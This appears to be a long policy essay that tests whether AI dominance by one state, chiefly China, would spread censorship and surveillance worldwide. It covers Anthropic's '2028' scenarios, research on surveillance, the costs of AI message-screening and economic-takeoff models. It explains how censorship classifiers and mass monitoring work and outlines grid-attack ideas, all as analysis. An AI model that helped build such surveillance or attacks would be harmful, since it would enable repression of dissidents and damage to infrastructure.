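# Whether AI dominance by one state would lead to worldwide censorship and surveillance

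## What is the claim, and what steps does it need?

Many policymakers and AI companies argue that AI will decide which states hold power in the coming decades, and that people everywhere would be less free if the wrong state won. They usually have China in mind. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) censors the internet at home and tracks its citizens through cameras, facial recognition and phone checks, most heavily in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. They argue that if China dominated AI, it would have the military and economic strength to spread those practices across the world. Supporters of US export controls, which keep the most advanced chips out of China, rely heavily on this argument.

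For the argument to work, "AI dominance" must mean a lead in AI so large and lasting that other states can neither match nor offset it. A country whose best models are a few months ahead of everyone else's has leadership, which is a much weaker position.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, used to train and run models. More compute has generally produced better models, which is why access to chips is contested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US company Anthropic, gave a rough illustration in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Some developers keep a model's trained parameters (its "weights") on their own servers and sell access,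 while others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Its maker cannot take it back or see what people do with it on their own machines.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *2028*, a policy paper released on 14 May 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *2028* starts from the premise that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is developed will shape the rules and norms for its use. It argues that authoritarian systems are a particular concern because rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which limited what governments could do, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Amodei made the same point in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,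 using the example of a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. Anthropic also argues that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that an AI frontier led by the CCP could "dramatically strengthen repression around the world".

The paper sets out two versions of the year 2028. In the good version, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in a few autocracies. In the bad version, Washington has failed to act, and Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling chips, renting compute in foreign data centres and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones to copy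 their abilities. China then deploys its slightly weaker models faster than the United States deploys its own, in the economy, the armed forces and hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread abroad, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap and good enough.

Anthropic has a financial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells frontier models, and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and government support for exports would hold back its Chinese competitors or enlarge the market for American AI. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic was the fourth most valuable private company in the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that Anthropic's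 paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest of its own, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by profit. Chhabra told the senators that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve firms anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China, and turning away customers costs money. Parts of the argument also predate the company. The commercial motive is a reason to check the argument closely, but it cannot settle whether the argument is right.

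### Two older arguments

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. In the same talk, according to AP's *Putin* (2017), he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. He did not predict how the ruler would use its power.

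A different worry arose from the technology China was already selling. Third Way, a Washington think tank, warned in 2022 that China might succeed in "exporting and normalizing its model of digital supremacy", and repeated the line in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), congressional testimony from CNAS, another think tank, listed three ways the model spreads: Chinese ownership of digital infrastructure, foreign governments that adopt Chinese-style laws, and Chinese influence in the bodies that write technical standards. All three were already happening while American companies led in AI.

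Amodei's January 2025 essay, like Putin's remark, is about dominance. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get them, the world would be bipolar, and China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses and pull ahead "not just for AI but for everything". Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such models for a while, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. Amodei said in a footnote that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance. The essay does not discuss censorship abroad.

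Over the following year the two arguments merged. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. A month later, the White House predicted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global AI standards, and complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape the standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan also made "global dominance" the United States' goal. By December Chhabra was telling senators that the leading country would "shape the 21st-century global order".

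The most alarming version of the claim is in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted its sentence "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". A critical essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, quoted its phrase "global totalitarian dictatorship", which describes the strongest form of the claim, that one regime would watch everybody.

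### Six steps

To get from a lead in AI to that outcome, six things have to be true.

1. AI makes repression much stronger than it is today.
2. One state gains a large lead in AI.
3. The lead lasts.
4. The lead turns into power over other states.
5. The leading state wants to spread censorship and surveillance abroad.
6. Other states cannot refuse.

Proponents have worked mostly on how a state would gain a lead in AI, how long the lead would last and how it would be turned into power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements under the name "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most of the research needed to improve AI. Progress will then depend on the quality of the AI a country already has, so whoever is ahead will improve faster, and even a small gap will widen until nobody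 can close it. The leader will use its AI for cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of drones, and missile defences good enough to blunt a nuclear strike. It will end up with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could overcome all its rivals together and stop every other AI programme by threat or by force.

The doctrine assumes that people will stay in control of the superintelligent systems they build. If they lost control, no state would dominate. Amadori and colleagues also observe that a state that won the race to build these systems might not remain stable internally.

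Much less work has gone into what the leading state would want. Proponents tend to infer this from how the CCP governs China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that harsh rule at home is weak evidence of a plan to impose it on others, and Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. The objection has force, but it doesn't settle the question, because a government could want something narrower than censorship everywhere. The CCP might care a great deal about what foreigners say on Taiwan, Tibet or the Tiananmen massacre and very little about how a distant country polices its own politics. That would be worldwide censorship of a few topics, which is far less than total censorship and surveillance.

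Whether other states would refuse is a separate question from how much power the dominant state has. Large states often fail to get what they ask of small ones despite their leverage, particularly when the demand concerns how a government treats its own people. A dominant state would have to want compliance enough to commit resources to securing it in one country after another, and to keep checking that each government complied.

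### Four routes

The six steps cover only coercion, where the leading state forces other governments to censor or watch their people. Censorship and surveillance could also spread in three other ways. The leading state or its firms could sell the tools to governments that want them. The state could watch or censor foreign users itself, through networks, cloud services or AI models it controls. Other governments could also copy its laws, standards and practices.

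| Step | Coercion | Supply | Direct reach | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes repression much stronger | Yes | No, but better tools sell better | No, but AI makes it cheaper | No, but success attracts copiers |
| One state gains a large lead | Yes | No | No | No |
| The lead lasts | Yes | No | No | No |
| The lead becomes power over other states | Yes | No | No; control of a widely used service is enough | No |
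| The state wants to spread censorship and surveillance | Yes | No; profit is enough | Yes, at least towards the users it can reach | No |
| Others cannot refuse | Yes | No; the buyer is willing | No, but users must stay on the service | No; the copier is willing |

Cases in the CNAS testimony show that the three shorter routes require little. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed a deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial recognition system. This is supply, and it needed only a seller and a buyer. Leaked moderation rules from TikTok, the Chinese-owned video platform, barred clips about Tibetan and Taiwanese independence in 2019. This is direct reach, and it worked because people abroad had chosen to use the app. China has also held seminars for foreign officials on managing the internet, and some of their governments later passed restrictive laws of their own. If the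 seminars influenced those laws, this is imitation, but the governments might have passed them anyway.

A lead in AI could still help a state spread censorship and surveillance through supply, direct reach and imitation. Better models attract more customers, which puts more foreign users within the state's reach, and other countries are more likely to imitate a rich and powerful country than a struggling one. But none of the three requires dominance, so all would remain possible even if a policy prevented Chinese dominance.

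### What the steps do to the odds

Coercion is the route that needs everything, and long chains of conditions behave in a way that intuition handles badly. Suppose that AI does make repression much stronger, and treat the size and the duration of the lead as a single condition. Four remain: a state gets a large and lasting lead, the lead gives it power over others, it wants to spread censorship and surveillance, and the others cannot refuse. Now give each condition an 80% chance, assuming in each case that the ones before it have come true. The chance of all four is

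0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. With 50% for each, it falls to about 6%. These numbers are invented and estimate nothing. They do show that a person can think every single step likely and still, without any inconsistency, expect the outcome not to happen.

Believers in the dominance doctrine can reasonably reply that the conditions are linked, so each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions are met. If a state could defeat all its rivals together, they would have almost no power to refuse, so the last condition might deserve 95% or more. If the lasting lead has a probability of 50% and the other three conditions 90% each, the product is about 36%, which is a serious risk when the outcome is worldwide dictatorship. Most of the disagreement is then about whether any state can get that far ahead and stay there, and what it would want if it did.

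The multiplication also covers coercion alone. Several routes can operate at once, so harm may be likely even if coercion is unlikely. If coercion had a 6% chance and supply an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 53%, although the two would lead to different outcomes.

### More repression, or repression everywhere

Supply and imitation work only through willing governments. They can still make the world considerably more repressive, because a ruler who could once track a few thousand opponents can now track millions of citizens, and a government whose censorship was clumsy can make it efficient. For people living under these governments, this may be the largest harm at issue. But a country whose courts, press and voters resist such tools will not adopt them just because its neighbour did. Extending repression to those countries would require coercion,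 or direct reach so broad that governments and users have no alternative service. Evidence that China has sold cameras to many governments therefore supports the prediction that repression will increase, but does little to show that it will become worldwide.

This distinction matters for reading Anthropic's paper, because its harmful scenario does not involve Chinese dominance. In introducing the paper, the company writes of Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones in 2028. So China does not lead either, in the sense of having the best models. It gains ground by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply, and the paper allows that these advantages could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models. The company forecasts that the foreign data centres will give the CCP "significant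 influence over those markets", meaning the countries that bought them, but it does not forecast worldwide censorship. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace to entrenched repression around the world.

The paper contains a broad warning about the CCP leading the AI frontier and a much more modest scenario that rests on China supplying AI to other governments and, perhaps, on its direct reach. The modest scenario is easier to believe because it requires neither a runaway lead nor conquest. It is also harder for the US to prevent by staying ahead. Even in the paper's good version of 2028, where American models are one to two years ahead, Chinese firms still sell AI to a group of autocracies, whose governments are the most likely to want it for surveillance.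 China then reaches America's 2028 capabilities in 2029 or 2030.

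## How much does AI add to a government's power to watch and censor?

How much harm such sales would do depends on what AI lets police and censors do that they could not do before. Governments opened letters and tapped telephones long before they had computers, but they usually lacked enough people to read and listen to everything they collected.

East Germany went further than most states in recruiting people to watch its citizens. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was one employee or informer for every 57 inhabitants. At the same ratio, China, with about 1.4 billion people, would need 24.5 million. The Stasi's files, which include informers' reports and summaries of wiretapped conversations, run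 to 111 kilometres, according to the archive's *About the archives*. People had to listen to each conversation, write the summary and find it again when an officer asked for it. The Stasi kept about 5,700 separate card indexes for finding records.

### From the camera to the arrest

Suppose a woman joins a street protest in a city with a modern surveillance system. Cameras record her face, the phone network logs her phone's location, and her bank records a card payment at a nearby shop. Collecting this data does not require AI, and it produces far more material than officers could look through.

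Police can use AI to identify a person from a photograph. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists, and compares it with lists made from identity-card photographs. It reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also more people who merely look like them. Voice recognition works in much the same way, and transcription software turns phone calls into text that an officer can search. Facial recognition systems can be very large. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered facial recognition covering at least 30 million people.

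The match gives the police a name, which they can link to her address, travel, relatives and earlier dealings with the authorities. Linking these records depends mostly on whether the government has joined up its databases, and ordinary software can do much of it. Another program then selects people to flag. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data and phone tracking with AI-driven risk scores.

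After that, an officer has to knock on her door. China has a dense network of people for this work, including neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. The state can use AI again once she is under arrest. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that Beijing was pushing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend judgements and sentences.

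### From the filter to the feed

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Many people talked about the exchange on Chinese social media until censors intervened. One user of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, recounts this in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

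A keyword filter could have blocked that message by searching for a banned phrase. But keyword filters miss puns, misspellings and pictures of text, and they delete harmless posts that contain the phrase. A classifier does better. Developers train it on posts that human censors have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, and it then scores each new post by how likely a censor would be to remove it. The platform can delete posts with high scores, publish those with low scores and send the doubtful cases to human reviewers.

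AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China and removes banned material within seconds, according to Ryan and colleagues. But they reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found that companies still wanted people for their cultural and political judgement. They also found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, sell their censorship systems to smaller ones, so firms that could never have built their own can now obey the law cheaply.

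A government can also leave a post up but bury it under other material. Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, calls this "flooding". In a crisis, the authorities put out masses of distracting material so that people miss the news. Generative AI makes this material almost free to write. Truex interviewed Roberts and Jennifer Pan of Stanford in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Pan was less worried about AI propaganda than many people are, because an audience has only so much attention, however much propaganda there is. She also pointed out that AI helps censors sort text but gives them far more of it to sort, and she did not know which effect would be larger.

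### Too few enforcers, or unwilling ones

A government may have too few people to watch everyone, or the people it has may refuse to do what it asks. Anthropic and Amodei's argument about human enforcers combines these two limits, which AI affects very differently.

AI has already done a lot to loosen the limit on how many people a government can watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems from countries including the United States, China and Russia, and describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of monitoring people.

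The unwillingness of enforcers is a harder limit to overcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their own institutions, explains that this has protected populations because soldiers and police come from the public. A government that treats the public too badly risks being overthrown by its own forces, or having them stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. The Stasi had enough people to watch an entire country and knew who its opponents were, but that did not stop civil-rights activists from occupying its Erfurt office in December 1989, or a crowd from storming its Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

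AI can partly reduce a ruler's dependence on other people. Informers have interests of their own and may shield a friend or invent a plot, and Roberts observed that a government which sorts its information by machine relies on them less. To end that dependence, a ruler would need machines that make arrests and break up crowds, like the drone army in Amodei's example. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare was not yet fully autonomous. For now, AI mostly helps a government find people, and the government still needs other people to act against them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI workers might also make strikes useless. But a ruler who replaced people with machines would depend on the machines, and Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to AI that escapes the control of the state.

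### What it costs to read everybody's messages

A rough calculation shows how far the limit on numbers has moved. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, with an average length of 30 tokens:

50,000,000 × 40 × 30 = 60 billion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read 2 billion messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each, for $6,000. Human readers who took ten seconds over each message would need about 694,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which would cost nearly $14 million if a shift cost $20.

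The ten-cent price is an assumption, and larger models cost much more than small ones, but even at a much higher price, AI would cost far less than the wages. At $1 per million tokens the bill is $60,000 a day, and at $10 it is $600,000, less than a twentieth of the wages. At $10, reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China at the same rate would cost about $6 billion a year. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent the equivalent of $198.5 billion on domestic security in 2019, so this would be about 3% of that budget.

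The calculation leaves out several things, including the instructions a model needs about what to look for. If 300 tokens of instructions went with every 30-token message, the cost would be eleven times higher, though sending messages in batches avoids most of this increase. More importantly, the government has to get the messages. It can order a domestic company to hand them over, but that does not work with a foreign company beyond its reach or a service whose encryption keeps even the operator from reading them.

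The model would also make mistakes. Suppose one message in 100,000 is about organising a protest, or 20,000 a day. Suppose also that the model catches 90% of these, or 18,000, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, or about 2 million. More than 99% of the flags are then false. If an officer spent a minute on each, checking them would take about 4,200 shifts a day, which is far fewer than 694,000 but still a large police operation. A second pass with a better model could remove many of the false alarms, though a government that mainly wants to frighten people may not care about them.

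### Does it reduce unrest?

The best evidence that surveillance AI works comes from a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja and three other economists. They collected nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

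Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after acquiring facial recognition, departments were hiring fewer officers and placing a larger share of recruits in desk jobs instead of patrols, which is what one would expect if the software were doing some of the surveillance.

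It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists got round this with the weather. When protests are under way elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people come out. So they asked whether weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it in places where the police already had more AI:

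unrest = β₁ × (AI stock) + β₂ × (favourable weather) + β₃ × (favourable weather × AI stock) + controls

The AI stock is all the AI that local police had bought up to the previous quarter, and β₃ measures how much it weakens the effect of weather on unrest. With each variable in standard deviations, β₂, the effect of weather at the average AI stock, was about 0.92, and β₃ was about −0.23. So a prefecture whose AI stock was one standard deviation above average saw about a quarter less unrest from the same weather. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that footage is of little use without a way to search it. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no detectable effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

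A quarter is a substantial effect, but the estimate is imprecise. In the main version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from roughly zero to nearly a half. The economists could not assign the technology to prefectures at random, and the news reports must have missed some unrest, although a separate count from Radio Free Asia showed similar levels. They have good evidence that the technology made some unrest less likely, but they explicitly do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

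Companies also benefited. In the two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a typical company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, many of them for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending at home helped pay for products that foreign governments could later buy.

### Where the censors struggle

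People can change their writing much more easily than their faces. Chinese internet users get around censors with puns, homophones and references outsiders would miss, and the censors then learn them. Roberts and Pan both described this as a game of cat and mouse.

Repression may also spoil the data that a censorship system needs. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a classifier has few examples of dissent to learn from. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. His summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that accuracy fell as earlier censorship increased, and fell furthest in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really believe. The system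 would then be least accurate when the government most needed it. Yang also found that more data did not easily fix the problem.

Writing from freer countries can fill some of the gap, which makes data from democracies valuable to repressive AI, as Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. Law thinks the remedy is limited, because people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't discuss politics in the same words as people on X, and foreigners hired to label posts would miss the slang. He expects human censors to remain part of the system for the foreseeable future. His best example is the 2022 protest against China's COVID-19 restrictions, in which people held up blank sheets of paper, leaving filters no words to detect.

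Law is an activist who wants to encourage dissidents, and his essay probably overstates how long censors will have trouble detecting new slogans. A classifier that learns only from labelled posts needs many examples of a slogan before it can recognise one. A large language model can follow written instructions, so an official can explain the slogan in a sentence and have the model look for it the same day. Protesters still get a head start, but only until someone in the censor's office notices the slogan. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the remaining need for human reviewers.

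They also report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly to monitor them well. Companies have little reason to improve the models for so few customers, so the Chinese government is funding models for those languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people say in them.

### Protest has not stopped

China is a good test of whether AI gives established autocracies the upper hand, and Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argue that the evidence there is ambiguous. According to the China Dissent Monitor, which records public protests, dissent kept rising while digital surveillance deepened. The 2022 movement against lockdowns grew for months despite heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the national leadership. People still get angry about unpaid wages and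 seized land when they can't post about them. Carrozza and colleagues add that surveillance may lower trust in the government, and research has linked low trust to more protest.

The rise in protest doesn't show that the technology fails, because a slowing economy could push up the number of protests while surveillance kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some protest. Their evidence is compatible with the weather study, which found that police AI weakened one cause of unrest without ending it. It counts against the strongest predictions, that a government with enough AI would no longer have anything to fear from its people. China has had extensive facial recognition for years, and its leaders still treat protest as a serious danger.

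Their other claim, which matters more for the rest of the world, is that AI offers more to governments that are becoming autocratic than to those that already are. China spent decades building its network of informers and local officials before it added the software, whereas a government that never did so can now buy surveillance as a package. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their account of China, where much of the control depends on people. A government with cameras but no neighbourhood committees will learn who attended a protest, but may lack the staff to do much about it. It could still do real damage by targeting a few organisers and journalists, which takes only a small police unit.

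### Does repression need the best models?

Most of the repression described so far used AI far less capable than today's best models. Chinese police bought the facial recognition in the weather study between 2013 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. Keyword filters are older still, and a small, cheap model can sort messages by topic. Sania and colleagues looked for the features that made their six systems useful for authoritarian ends. They found centralised government data, gaps in regulation, human checks that users ignored, and software that recorded traits such as membership of a minority, none of which a better model would supply. But they set out to study choices in design and use, so their list can't show how much capability matters.

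The argument that frontier AI matters rests on what future models could do. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make existing forms of surveillance cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. Making surveillance cheaper and more pervasive doesn't obviously require a lead, because older models also get cheaper. Amodei imagines more ambitious uses, such as a model that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Such a list might be full of errors, since even a very good model would be guessing at private beliefs. But a government could act on it anyway, and the fear of being on it would silence people.

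He also expects powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system, and a lead in AI could make a large difference here. A government can usually compel a company at home to hand over its citizens' messages, but it can't compel a company abroad, so it would have to break in. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic warns that the CCP would have had first access to such a system if a Chinese laboratory had built it first. The same skill also helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025.

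A state can watch and censor its own people quite effectively with AI that is years out of date, so denying it the most advanced AI would not prevent this. A lead in AI would matter more for reading the messages of people abroad, because the state could use it to find security flaws in the systems that carry them. That advantage would last only until the people defending those systems had a model good enough to find the flaws first.

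## Would leading in AI give one state military and economic control over others?

Controlling foreign governments takes far more power than reading their citizens' messages. To force censorship on the whole world, a state would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power to overcome all its rivals combined.

A state could become very powerful without gaining control over every other state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has overcome that deterrent too, and its rivals' fate depends on its decisions. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to coerce countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, but dictating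 censorship laws to the United States, China, Russia or India would take a strategic monopoly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most accounts of how a state would get so far ahead begin with AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

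A small lead could matter much more once AI research is automated. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and each country's progress becomes ten times faster on the day it automates its research. By the time the follower automates, the leader has made as much progress in six months as it would have made in five years at the old rate. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is now as large as the gap between the AI of 2021 and the AI of 2026. This assumes that the follower can't steal or copy the leader's work in the meantime, and that research doesn't stall for lack of chips or electricity.

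*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument from AI to technology in general. It asks how much extra research effort would produce a century of progress in ten years, and uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is the total research effort, A is the level that technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 reflects that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and the exponent of −2.4 reflects that people tend to make the easier discoveries first. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is roughly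 620-fold.

In the paper's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has matched the human total, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Some research also needs laboratories, machines and time, so to be safe the paper raises the increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. It still concludes that such progress is more likely than not.

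The weak point in this argument is that a century of progress may not be spread evenly across fields. The paper expects mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on simulation to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. A country could make extraordinary progress on average and still have to build, test and repair its new missile interceptors at about the normal pace.

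### A much bigger economy

AI could also make one country much richer than the others. Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 20% a year and the other at 3%. After ten years the first is larger by a factor of

(1.20 ÷ 1.03)^10 ≈ 4.6

and produces 82% of their combined output. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Leader's yearly growth, against 3% for the follower | Size ratio after 10 years | Size ratio after 20 years |
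|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 21 |
| 30% | 10 | 105 |

The lowest rate adds 3.8 percentage points to normal growth, the boost that RAND, an American research organisation, found in simulations of an economy that embraces AI agents. The highest is the threshold for "explosive" growth in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so even 20% would be far outside historical experience. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

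Growth could also accelerate if AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another and initially grows at 6% a year, while the smaller one grows at 3%. The larger country would be 3.5 times as big as the smaller one after ten years and 11 times as big after fifteen. Soon after that, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so the equation can only describe a limited period before land, energy or minerals run short.

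All these sums treat each country as if it were alone. Forethought takes up what happens when it isn't:

- Countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. The United States and its allies together already have that much.
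- No country makes everything it needs. The United States can't make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a sudden break with its suppliers would be very costly.
- Followers can copy. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented, and companies competing for foreign customers would spread the leader's inventions themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would probably help to build new machines in places like Germany.

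Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology, and doubts that it would make one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country years ahead, or perhaps only months, might keep its lead despite them unless its rivals attacked or blockaded it. This is possible, but it assumes the very rapid progress that is in dispute. Even with such progress, someone in another country could buy one of the leader's robots and take it apart to copy it.

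*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, is the most detailed attempt to model these forces together. It simulates a leader and a follower thousands of times, varying how fast technology spreads, how much AI learns from use and how quickly wealth turns into hardware. The two move back towards equality in only about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusts, the leader is 100 times richer than the follower after 20 years.

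Sytsma drew each assumption evenly from a wide range, so these figures aren't probabilities. The parameter that determines whether a technology lead shrinks or reinforces itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs began with a self-reinforcing lead. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The study does show that extreme gaps depend heavily on self-improving AI. Without it, they were rare, and a follower that responded forcefully once the leader was five times richer avoided a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases, compared with 12% when AI could improve itself.

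Sytsma also warns that economic dominance does not by itself give a state the power to coerce others. The American economy is more than a hundred times the size of Cuba's, and the United States has kept an embargo on the island since 1962, yet Cuba still has one ruling party and a censored press. A rich state can buy soldiers, weapons and allies, and it can threaten to cut off services that other countries depend on. But a government that thinks a concession would endanger its survival may put up with poverty instead.

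### Hacking and broken codes

A state could turn a lead in AI into power much more quickly through hacking, because software needs no factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. For example, attackers could make many internet-connected thermostats switch on and off together, which would send surges through the grid and burn out transformers that take years to replace. Power and water companies often run old software that they can't easily update, so attackers may have a long time to find a way in.

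In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A few days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful features, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. But the companies were worried that AI would make hacking easier for many attackers, in which case no single state would have a monopoly on it.

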